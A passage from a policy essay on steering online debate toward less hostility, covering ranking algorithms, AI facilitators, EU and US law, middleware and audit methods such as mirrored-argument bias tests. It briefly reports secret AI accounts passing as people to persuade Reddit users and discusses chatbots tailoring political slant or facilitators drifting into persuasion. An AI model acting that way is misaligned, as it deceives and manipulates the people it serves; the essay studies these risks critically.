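This answers most of Mouffe's objection, since it uses her distinction between enemies and adversaries. It answers Kreiss and McGregor less well, because a group with more to be angry about will break a rule against anger more often, so even an evenly applied rule will demote more of its posts. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri add that moderation under such a rule removes a larger share of that group's posts by mistake. They prefer changes to ranking partly for that reason, but a ranking that relies on a classifier has the same problem. In Tech Policy Press' *Algorithmic systems designed to reduce polarization could hurt democracy, not help it*, Austin Clyde fears that algorithms hide systematic discrimination inside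 a black box.

Facebook's change avoided much of this because giving less weight to comments and shares requires recognising that a post is political, but not scoring its wording.

It is also unclear how much the new rankings transformed conflict, because only one of the three measures Stray and colleagues chose to assess this, affective polarisation, changed.

### Influence that bypasses reasoning

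Suppose someone slips a mild sedative into the tea before a residents' meeting. The discussion goes better, and some residents are glad of it afterwards. Most would still feel wronged if they found out, because someone changed their behaviour without giving them a reason. Philosophers often call influence manipulative when it bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits a weakness in it, and some add that the influence must be hidden. On this view, drugging the tea wrongs the residents even if the meeting goes better.

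Nudges raise the same worry. Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler popularised the term, which means a change in how choices are presented that affects what people do without banning any option or making it much more costly. The standard example is a canteen that puts fruit at eye level. Defenders point out that the canteen has to put the food somewhere, and the same argument is made for reordering feeds, since posts have to appear in some order. Critics answer that a nudge often works because people don't notice it, so the freedom to choose otherwise protects them less than it seems to.

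Whether a calmer feed bypasses users' reasoning depends on how accurately it represents their opponents. Americans greatly overestimate how many social media users post toxic comments. A feed that shows less abuse can therefore give them better evidence about their opponents, and warmer feelings are then reasonable. But if many of those opponents are calling for violence, a feed that hides the calls gives people worse evidence, and their warmer feelings rest on a mistake. Researchers can check this by comparing users' beliefs about the other side with surveys of that side. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge measured one such belief, how much the other side supports violence, and found no change.

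Community Notes does well by this standard. A note gives readers a reason to doubt a post, and, as *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* points out, they can ignore it. An AI coach is harder to judge. The writer sees each suggestion and can refuse it, but the recipient may credit the writer with patience that came from the software. Labelling the message would correct that impression but might make it seem insincere.

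Ovadya and Thorburn accept that it is an open question whether bridging can respect people's agency, and add that a similar doubt may apply to any system that allocates attention. That would make engagement-based ranking no better, but it would not resolve the doubt about bridging. A depolarising ranking is also meant to change how users feel, whereas engagement-based ranking does so as a side effect. A company that sets out to change its users' feelings has a stronger duty to tell them, although one that knows about a harmful side effect and keeps quiet is also at fault.

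### Who may choose the target

Even if the target is good, whoever chooses it needs the authority to do so. *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* (2025) treats private governance and state regulation as potential substitutes, and both have serious weaknesses.

American companies can claim a legal right to choose how they select and rank posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court's majority opinion treated a platform's use of its own standards to select and order posts as protected expression. The Court did not settle whether this covers recommendation algorithms. Brown thinks it is hard to avoid concluding that it does, since a chief executive who adopts bridging-based ranking because she wants less polarisation is arguably expressing a view, just as she would be by banning hate speech.

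That right would protect her from the government, but it would not give her authority over her users. A newspaper editor has the same freedom, but readers who dislike the result can buy another paper, while users of a dominant platform may have nowhere else to go. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority* gives the example of Myanmar, where Facebook had great power over what people could know because they had few other sources. The fewer alternatives people have, the less a company can justify its choice of target by pointing to its own freedom.

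An elected government has a mandate from voters that companies lack, but it also has an interest in classifying criticism of itself as divisive. Brown warns that a state with control over the choice of ranking might abuse it. The R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* concludes that most of the mandates American legislators are considering would probably do more harm than good.

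Users could also decide together. Ovadya and Thorburn would ideally leave the choice to the people it affects, for example through citizens' assemblies combined with tools like Polis. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri want society, not platforms, to decide how to measure conflict, using public measures that outside groups have agreed in advance. Either approach would give a target more authority than a company's private decision would. But a majority could still choose a target that silences a minority, and billions of users in different countries are not a single society and have no shared way to decide.

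Brown raises another possibility, spreading out the power to steer debate. States could limit the size of platforms, or fund public forums that use different rankings, without dictating any ranking. Each operator's choice would then matter less because people could leave. However, people who move to a calm forum may already be calm, so this arrangement might reduce hostility the least, even though it has the best claim to legitimacy.

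### Three hard cases

#### A civil rights campaign that scores as divisive

A campaigner writes that the police have been stopping Black teenagers on the high street for ten years, and that every councillor who defended them should be ashamed. One of the rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge counted "moral outrage" and "alienation" against a post, so it might well demote this one. That would contradict the theory behind the ranking, because the post attacks a policy and the people responsible for it without denying anyone's dignity. A critic whose objections appear in Crooked Timber's *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy* (2024) complains that "toxicity" has no agreed definition and that people sometimes use the word to avoid hard debates. A narrower rule reduces this risk. Piccardi and colleagues required at least four of eight signs of hostility, which would probably leave the post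 where it was.

Suppose instead that the campaigner urges supporters to shun a party that defends segregation, refuse all cooperation with it and distrust anyone who votes for it. The post could well show four of the eight signs. Conflict transformation favours demoting it. Kreiss and McGregor ask whether it is bad for democracy if citizens dislike a party that acts illiberally, and on their view the demotion protects the wrong side. A platform that applies its rule here puts peace between the groups ahead of the campaign, and it should say so.

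A ranking system should judge posts by how they treat opponents, not by how much hostility they provoke. Even a polite demand for equal rights can provoke hostility, so a system that directly minimised hostility could hide the demand.

#### A dispute in which one side has its facts wrong

Opponents of the closure insist that ambulances won't get through, but the published plan exempts ambulances. Both sides might approve of a statement that residents have different views on ambulance access, but it would mislead everybody. Ovadya and Thorburn concede that bridging may be too neutral a goal where the quality of information matters much more than mutual understanding. Mouffe's theory doesn't justify the error either, since the conflicts she considers permanent are about values.

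Peacebuilders try to understand each party's interests and respect everyone's dignity. A facilitator can do both while quoting the plan, then ask what else worries people about emergencies. Quoting the plan also respects people's reasoning, which silently demoting their posts would not do. This case is easy because anyone can check the plan. If residents disagreed about whether the closure would ruin the shops, the facilitator should set out the competing forecasts without picking one.

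#### An accurate summary of an extreme minority

If three of thirty participants want to stop members of one religion from trading on the street, an AI facilitator could leave this out of its summary, or soften it to "some concern about the street's changing character", which more people would endorse. The softer version misrepresents the three and hides a threat from the traders, who have the most reason to know about it. Zaghouani proposes letting participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them, with extra challenges for people in small opinion clusters. The traders should have the same right, since the summary affects them.

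A summary can be accurate without offering a compromise. Adversaries, in Mouffe's sense, share a commitment to liberty and equality, even if they interpret it differently. Excluding a religion from trade violates both, so the facilitator has no reason to look for a middle position. The summary should record the proposal once, with the number of people who support it, because repeating an unusual proposal in every round may give it extra weight.

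### Four tests of acceptable influence

People who disagree about whether to steer debate towards less hostility may still agree on which methods are acceptable. Four tests are plausible: whether people consented to the influence, whether the operator could defend it in public, whether people can undo it, and whether it moves opinion in the way that informed deliberation would.

| Test | Example that passes | Example that fails | What the test can miss |
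|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Volunteers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge | Secret AI accounts on r/changemyview | Authors whose posts lose readers |
| Publicity | Community Notes' published formula | Twitter's secret boost for Musk's posts | Bad aims that a government announces openly |
| Reversibility | A calmer feed with an off switch | X's algorithm, because switching it off did not reverse the shift in opinion | Secret influence that soon fades |
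| Resemblance to deliberation | Ordinary chatbots' effect on average opinion | Their effect on the gap between parties | How people reached their conclusions |

Volunteers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge gave informed consent but did not know which ranking they had. That is reasonable in an experiment, because knowing could have changed their answers. A platform that reorders everyone's feed doesn't get the same kind of consent from a line in its terms of service. Readers also can't consent on behalf of authors, some of whom could lose most of their audience if a platform made the change for everyone.

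Thaler and Sunstein favour a version of the publicity test, under which a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its own citizens. This test rules out secretly putting a sedative in people's tea. But China's rules on recommendation algorithms are public, so openness can't be enough to make steering legitimate. Publishing an algorithm's formula also helps some people more than others. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* cites a study of four culturally distinct countries in which understanding of social media algorithms varied substantially by country and demographic group.

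Reversibility is in tension with effectiveness, since treatments that wear off within two weeks are easily reversible but achieve little. Stray and colleagues count it as a strength that a platform could run their rankings indefinitely, but the longer a ranking runs, the more important it is to be able to turn it off. Turning it off restores the old feed but may not reverse changes in users' opinions.

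Comparison with deliberation, which DeliberationBench uses, is the only one of these tests that measures where people's opinions end up. It needs a deliberative poll on the same question, which seldom exists. The sedative would also pass this test if the drugged residents happened to reach the conclusions of an informed assembly. And Mouffe would deny that deliberation is a neutral standard, because she holds that no procedure is neutral.

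Whoever runs a tool should at least make its target public, because people can't object to a target they don't know about. They should also get consent in experiments and private conversations, where asking is easy. Nobody can ask everyone who sees a default feed, so the nearest substitute for consent there is an off switch. A platform could meet these conditions by announcing a rule against contemptuous posts, telling authors when it demotes their posts and letting readers turn the rule off. The campaigner who wants supporters to shun the segregationist party would still lose readers, but would know which rule to challenge and who is responsible for it.

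## Safeguards against misuse, and how well they work

A platform could announce a rule against contemptuous posts but enforce it more strictly against one party. To prevent this, outsiders need to be able to detect it, and someone needs the power to make the platform change. Different kinds of misuse call for different safeguards, and each safeguard has gaps.

| Risk | Safeguard | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
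| A platform secretly tilts its ranking | Published code, audits, data for researchers | Outsiders see only part of the system |
| Users dislike the ranking they get | Off switches, feeds from third parties | Few people change the default |
| An AI passes as a person | A duty to disclose | Deceivers can ignore it |
| A moderator or mediator favours one side | Tests with mirrored arguments | Real arguments are rarely exact mirror images |
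| A wrong decision costs someone their audience | Stated reasons and human appeal | Ordinary ranking may not count as a decision |
| The tool's aim suits whoever chose it | Citizens' panels, a public log | Operators can usually ignore them |

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to online platforms in general since February 2024. It puts extra duties on very large services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). The text that the Council of the European Union adopted includes these duties:

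- Platforms other than small companies must explain which criteria matter most in their recommender systems, and why. If they offer several rankings, users must be able to switch easily from the feed itself.
- Very large platforms must offer a version of each feed that does not use profiling, which means predicting people's interests or behaviour from their personal data.
- Every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, very large services must assess the risks they pose to elections, civic discourse and fundamental rights. They must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit.
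- A platform that removes or demotes a post for breaking its rules must tell the author why, and whether it used automated tools. Authors can appeal free of charge for at least six months, and software alone may not decide the appeal.
- Very large services must give data to vetted researchers who study these risks.

A platform can explain its criteria without publishing a formula. For example, it could say that it gives a lot of weight to how likely a post is to get replies, but not how many likes one reply equals.

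The duty to give reasons has a bigger gap. If a platform demotes the campaigner's post about police stops under a rule against contempt, it must tell her why. But if it ranks posts by approval from opposing camps, and hers ranks low because few opponents like it, she has broken no rule. The platform may then not have to explain, even if she loses just as many readers.

### Enforcement of the Digital Services Act

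The European Commission's list of designated platforms and search engines, last updated on 6 November 2026, records three fines under the DSA: €120 million for X, €200 million for the shopping site Temu and €550 million for its rival AliExpress. The Temu fine concerned illegal products, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*, as did the AliExpress fine. X's breaches included misleading blue checkmarks and an advertising archive that researchers could not use properly (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

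None of these fines was for how a company ranked political posts. The Commission opened an investigation into X's recommender systems in January 2026 but has listed no finding from it.

In the closest case, the Commission reached a preliminary finding on 6 November 2026 that TikTok's main feed draws users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials called it the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based ranking (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). TikTok can still contest the finding. A similar case about political hostility would be harder to prove, since the field experiments found small effects or none.

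Companies can also complete risk assessments without reducing the risks they identify. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission says that Meta identified the risk from scam advertisements in its first four annual assessments, but that the risk remained largely unchanged. If Meta has made little progress on fraud, which nobody defends, a yearly report is unlikely to achieve much on civic discourse, where people disagree about what counts as harm.

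Fines alone may not change this. *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design* (Chapman, 2026) puts Meta's revenue at $650 million a day, so a fine the size of X's would cost it a few hours' revenue. The maximum fine is far higher, at 6% of annual worldwide turnover. Chapman wants independent monitors to check whether a redesign reduces harm. Besides being fined, X submitted a plan to fix its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, and the Commission accepted the plan in July 2026.

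#### Appeals

The evidence on appeals is discouraging. A question in the European Parliament, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, cites an investigation in which people reported illegal content and challenged platforms that refused to act. Their internal complaints succeeded 24% of the time in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. Even after people had tried every remedy, platforms removed only 57% of the reported illegal content, which makes it less likely that the success rate fell because platforms made better first decisions. Some cases went more than 180 days without a decision.

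These figures concern people who wanted posts removed. Authors who want posts restored may fare better or worse, but they use the same complaint system. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* lists complaint handling among the duties that drew the most negative opinions from auditors.

#### Chatbots

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. The extra duties start four months after a service receives notice, so they should apply to ChatGPT from about the end of December. The profiling rule, as currently worded in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, covers search engines as well as platforms, but only their recommender systems. It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer counts as a recommendation. If it does, users might gain a right to answers that are not based on profiling, which would help against chatbots that adjust the political slant of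 their answers to the user.

### The AI Act on manipulation and disclosure

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that tells voters the wrong polling day might meet all these conditions, but one that uses accurate facts to shift people's views on a fuel tax by a few points almost certainly doesn't, even if millions of people use it.

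The Act also requires companies to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one, unless it is obvious. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. It covers an AI facilitator in a residents' discussion, but probably not an AI coach that helps someone reword a message, because the recipient is talking to a human. A separate duty to label AI-written text on matters of public interest does not apply to text that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for.

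Honest operators seem to lose little by disclosing a bot, since groups with an openly labelled ArgumentBot still made more arguments than groups without a bot. Disclosure does less to protect people from persuasion. In the experiment with chatbots that argued for Harris or Trump, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their views. A duty to disclose helps against secret accounts like those on r/changemyview only if a platform or regulator can detect them, because the people running them have already decided not to disclose.

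### American law after *Moody v. NetChoice*

American regulators have much less room to act. *Moody v. NetChoice* concerned laws that Florida and Texas passed in 2021 to stop large platforms from suppressing certain speech. The Texas law barred platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint they expressed. In July 2024 the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws applied to.

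The majority also wrote, as guidance for those courts, that the First Amendment protects a platform's own standards for selecting and ordering posts, so a state may not override them just to get a better balance of views. A law requiring every platform to use bridging-based ranking would face the same objection, since its purpose would be to change the mix of opinions people see.

The Court did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of their own. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also doubted whether a platform is expressing itself if it leaves an AI to decide what counts as hateful. A company that deliberately demotes contempt could therefore have strong protection, while one that only predicts clicks might have less. States might then be freer to regulate engagement-based ranking than ranking meant to calm debate.

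Later rulings have explored these gaps:

- In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to treat TikTok's recommendations as its own speech. The law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts therefore did not block a lawsuit over a dangerous video that TikTok had recommended to a ten-year-old, who died.
- In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle hate speech, extremism and disinformation. It found that the state was probably compelling speech on controversial subjects.
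- In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), the same court let California enforce most of a law that restricts personalised "addictive feeds" for children. It held that whether such a feed is expressive depends on the facts about each platform.

The *X Corp.* ruling matters most for steering, because it puts even transparency requirements at risk. A state can probably require a platform to disclose plain facts, such as how many posts it removed. It will have more trouble requiring a company to explain its view of extremism, which is close to what the DSA's risk assessments involve.

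### Who changes the default

Few people switch off a ranking algorithm. In 2016, soon after Twitter introduced its algorithmic timeline, the company said that only 2% of users had turned it off (Statt, *Twitter says barely anyone disables its algorithmic timeline*). Yet in a 2024 poll for the campaign group People v. Big Tech, 61% of EU respondents wanted feeds based on behavioural profiling turned off.

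The gap may exist partly because of how the pollsters described profiling, and partly because people didn't know about the switch or found it too much trouble. In X's 2023 experiment, roughly a quarter of those who finished had started on the chronological feed, which X offered in a tab beside the algorithmic one. These were active users who had agreed to join a study, so the figure can't be applied to the public, but it suggests that more people use an alternative when they can see it.

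Platforms have reasons to make feeds without profiling inconvenient to use. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Meta by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram users could choose a feed without profiling, but the apps switched back to the profiled one whenever users reopened them or moved to another section. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep the user's choice and make the option easy to find.

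Meta argued that the order should last only until that month's Dutch elections and that the changes would take six to twelve months. It made the required changes on 6 January 2026, although about 4% of users could not see them until at least mid-March. An appeal court upheld the order in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. The ruling covers only users in the Netherlands.

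Other complaints concern what users get after switching. *DSA complaint Youtube* (2026), from the network of digital rights groups EDRi, accuses Google of making YouTube's alternative hard to reach. It says that people who find it get a blank screen and lose their watch history. An off switch that works this way penalises people for using it.

Low use of such switches therefore cannot count as consent to the default. It also limits their effect on society as a whole. If 4% of users chose a feed that narrowed their thermometer gap by 1.5 points, the average gap across all users would narrow by only 0.06 points. The switch would still protect those who use it, but reducing hostility overall requires changing the default, which again raises the question of who may choose it.

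The Commission itself seems to lack figures on how often people use these controls. Fabbri notes that it invited bids for research on this in August 2025.

### Feeds built by other people

Middleware would let users choose a ranking or moderation service from someone other than the platform. For example, a civil rights group could offer one feed and a newspaper another. An owner who biased the platform's own ranking would then reach fewer people. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) cites research in which a choice of algorithms benefited users as well as creators who serve small audiences.

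Bluesky has let users build their own feeds since 2023. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, analysed 88,302 of these feeds and interviewed 24 of their creators, plus two developers of feed-building tools. They used likes as a stand-in for subscribers, because Bluesky doesn't reveal who reads a feed. Among feeds with any likes, the median had three, and only 121 had more than 1,000.

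The feeds had 1.32 million likes in total, and the researchers found 33.2 million accounts, so at most about 4% of accounts had liked a feed. Actual use is probably higher, because people can read a feed without liking it, but 4% is still low for a network that advertises "algorithmic choice". Creators told the researchers that newcomers often don't know custom feeds exist, and that Bluesky's list of popular feeds has hardly changed in two years.

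Independent creators are also at a disadvantage. Bluesky has long had data on clicks and views for its own feed that outsiders lacked, although it has begun to share some of it. Most creators are unpaid. One large news feed earned $2,000 to $3,000 from advertising in a year, and the developer of a tool that hosts thousands of feeds said donations no longer covered the cost of the servers. As Zhou and colleagues were finishing their paper, a personalised "For You" feed became the most liked on the network, so many users may want the kind of ranking that middleware was meant to replace.

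Middleware spreads the power to steer readers among more people, but doesn't remove it. The creator of one medical feed described including posts about Israel bombing hospitals, on the grounds that they were medically relevant, although some readers might take offence. That is a reasonable editorial decision, and readers who disagree can leave. But a feed with 50,000 subscribers could mislead many people before anybody checked it, and its creator may have no staff to handle complaints.

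Browser extensions are another possible safeguard. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes one by Kolluri and colleagues that lets users reorder their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom or usefulness. But the extension can rearrange only what the platform has already sent.

### Published code and outside audits

In March 2023 Twitter published much of its ranking code. The accompanying notes showed that the system predicted how likely a user was to take each of several actions, multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. A reply had a weight of 13.5, 27 times the 0.5 given to a like.

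Suppose a reader has a 4% chance of liking the comment that calls cyclists parasites and a 5% chance of replying to it. For the shopkeeper's comment about deliveries, the chances are 10% and 1%. Using only these two weights:

- Parasites: 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.05 = 0.695
- Shopkeeper: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185

Anyone reading the notes could see that the formula rewarded posts that start arguments. Within hours of Twitter releasing the code, readers also found labels in it that recorded whether an author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. Twitter said it used the labels only for statistics, and it removed them.

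But Twitter did not publish the trained model that produced the probabilities, so nobody outside could calculate the score of a real post. Publishing code also can't prove that a company runs the same code on its servers, or that it won't change the code next week. Community Notes is easier to check because X also releases the notes and ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos used them to refit the model and found a second divide among raters.

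Audits by browser extension avoid this problem by recording what people see. Without access to the company's systems, the February 2023 audit of Twitter found that engagement-based ranking increased hostility. Such audits can show that one party's posts reach fewer people, but not whether the platform's owner intended it. They also depend on volunteers and usually miss what people see on phones.

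Researchers' right to data under the DSA could fill some of these gaps. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*, researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since October 2025, and a new portal handles their applications. Platforms can ask regulators to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Regulators also withhold information from the public. Fabbri (2026) notes in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the public first saw the full decision against X when a committee of the US House of Representatives released it.

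### Testing with the same argument from both sides

A symmetry test gives a system two inputs that differ only in which side they favour, and checks whether it treats them alike. To test a moderation filter, an auditor could write 100 pairs of comments, with the same insult aimed at cyclists in one comment and drivers in the other. Suppose the filter removes both comments in 10 pairs and neither in 78. It treats the comments differently in the other 12 pairs, removing only the insult to drivers in 10 and only the insult to cyclists in 2.

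Only those 12 pairs can be evidence of bias. If the filter were fair, each would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time. The auditor would therefore have good reason to suspect bias and to write more pairs.

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a test of this kind for chatbots, using 1,350 pairs of political requests. It scored its own Claude Opus 4.1 at 95% for even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% and Meta's Llama 4 at 66%. One of Anthropic's models graded the answers, so any bias in that model could have affected the scores, and newer models have since replaced all three. The method is more useful than the ranking because anyone can repeat the test when a company updates its model.

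The same test would suit an AI mediator. An auditor could submit three opinions for closing the high street and two against, then reverse every opinion and submit them again. If the mediator's statement gives the minority less weight when it opposes the closure than when it supports it, the mediator has a slant. This test would address a doubt about the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly, where comparing groups could not reveal a slant that affected them all.

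Mirrored arguments are hard to write when they involve factual claims. If a street plan exempts ambulances, a mediator should treat "ambulances can get through" and "ambulances can't get through" differently. An auditor who counted that as bias would push the mediator towards false balance. The test works best for insults, values and tone, and needs human judgement when one side is wrong.

### Public control of a tool's aims

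A fair test doesn't settle what the tool should aim for. In their follow-up paper on the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues give an example of the public changing an algorithm's aims. The American system for allocating donated kidneys took account of waiting time and expected years of life, and critics objected that it might treat older people unfairly. After a 20-year process that included public consultation, a new formula weighed ten factors, and both doctors and patients' groups praised it.

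Citizens could settle similar questions for an AI mediator. Suppose five residents would rate one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, and another 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6. Adding up the ratings favours the first, by 38 to 34. Comparing the lowest ratings favours the second, by 6 to 2. Software can apply either rule, but engineers have no special authority to decide how much a dissenter should count.

People can also exaggerate their ratings. If the fifth resident reports ratings of 0 for the first statement and 10 for the second, the totals become 36 and 38, and the second wins under both rules. Tessler and colleagues give this risk as a reason to have the mediator combine rankings instead.

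In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans use Polis to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the results. The model did about as well on general tests as one trained on the company's own principles, and showed less social bias. So public input need not make a system worse. But Anthropic decided how to turn the votes into principles, and was not obliged to use them in its products. A panel has real control only if the operator must follow the panel's decision or publicly explain why it won't.

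#### Keeping facilitation apart from persuasion

A council that wants the high street closed should not write the instructions for the AI facilitating the debate. It could have a panel of residents from both sides approve the instructions, then freeze them until the discussion ends. The AI company's pay and the training of its model should also not depend on how far opinions move. Otherwise the AI could gradually start persuading people, even though nobody decided that it should.

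A public log of the questions the AI asked, whose proposals it repeated and which ones it left out of its summaries would help residents check how it facilitated. In the charity experiment, transcripts led the researchers to suspect that repetition had influenced where the money went, even though participants felt well heard. The DSA already requires platforms to send the reasons for their moderation decisions to a public database. This could serve as a model, but no comparable rule covers facilitators.

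Appeals to a human reviewer are harder to provide at scale because classifiers make so many errors. In the earlier example of a million comments, a filter that was right 95% of the time wrongly flagged 49,500 acceptable ones. If one author in ten appealed and each appeal took five minutes, reviewers would need more than 400 hours. Unless the platform flags fewer comments or hires more reviewers, the queue grows until most disputes are over before anyone reviews the appeals. For a group of five residents, by contrast, a human facilitator could stay on call.

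### Safeguards that conflict

Some safeguards weaken others. Auditors need data about what people see and do, but that data can reveal people's politics. A browser extension used for an audit also records posts by the volunteer's friends, who never agreed to take part. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Bluesky could give feed creators anonymous totals, such as how many people clicked on a post. But if a feed has only three subscribers, a total can nearly identify who clicked. A minimum audience size would protect readers but deny data to most of the feed creators who need it.

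Publishing a ranking's exact rules helps attackers as well as auditors. Attackers who know how a classifier scores compassion can write insults that still score well, and those who know how Polis scores agreement can work out where a few fake accounts would do the most damage. But if the rules are secret, users have to trust the platform's owner. One compromise is to publish the aims and criteria and let independent auditors inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

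The hardest conflict is between government oversight and freedom from government pressure. A regulator that can fine a platform for harming "civic discourse" could pressure it to suppress lawful criticism without giving an order. China's algorithm rules, which require both an off switch for users and approved content, show that the same law can protect users and impose political control.

The DSA contains some protection against this. In a crisis, the Commission can require platforms to reduce a serious threat to public security or health, but only for up to three months, extendable by up to three more, and each platform chooses its own measures. American law is stricter. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing speech that the officials dislike. But coercion can be hard to prove. A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*,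 the Court ruled that people who blamed government pressure for the removal of their posts could not sue, because they had not shown a clear enough link between the pressure and the platforms' actions. A public record of every request that officials make to a platform would make such links easier to trace.
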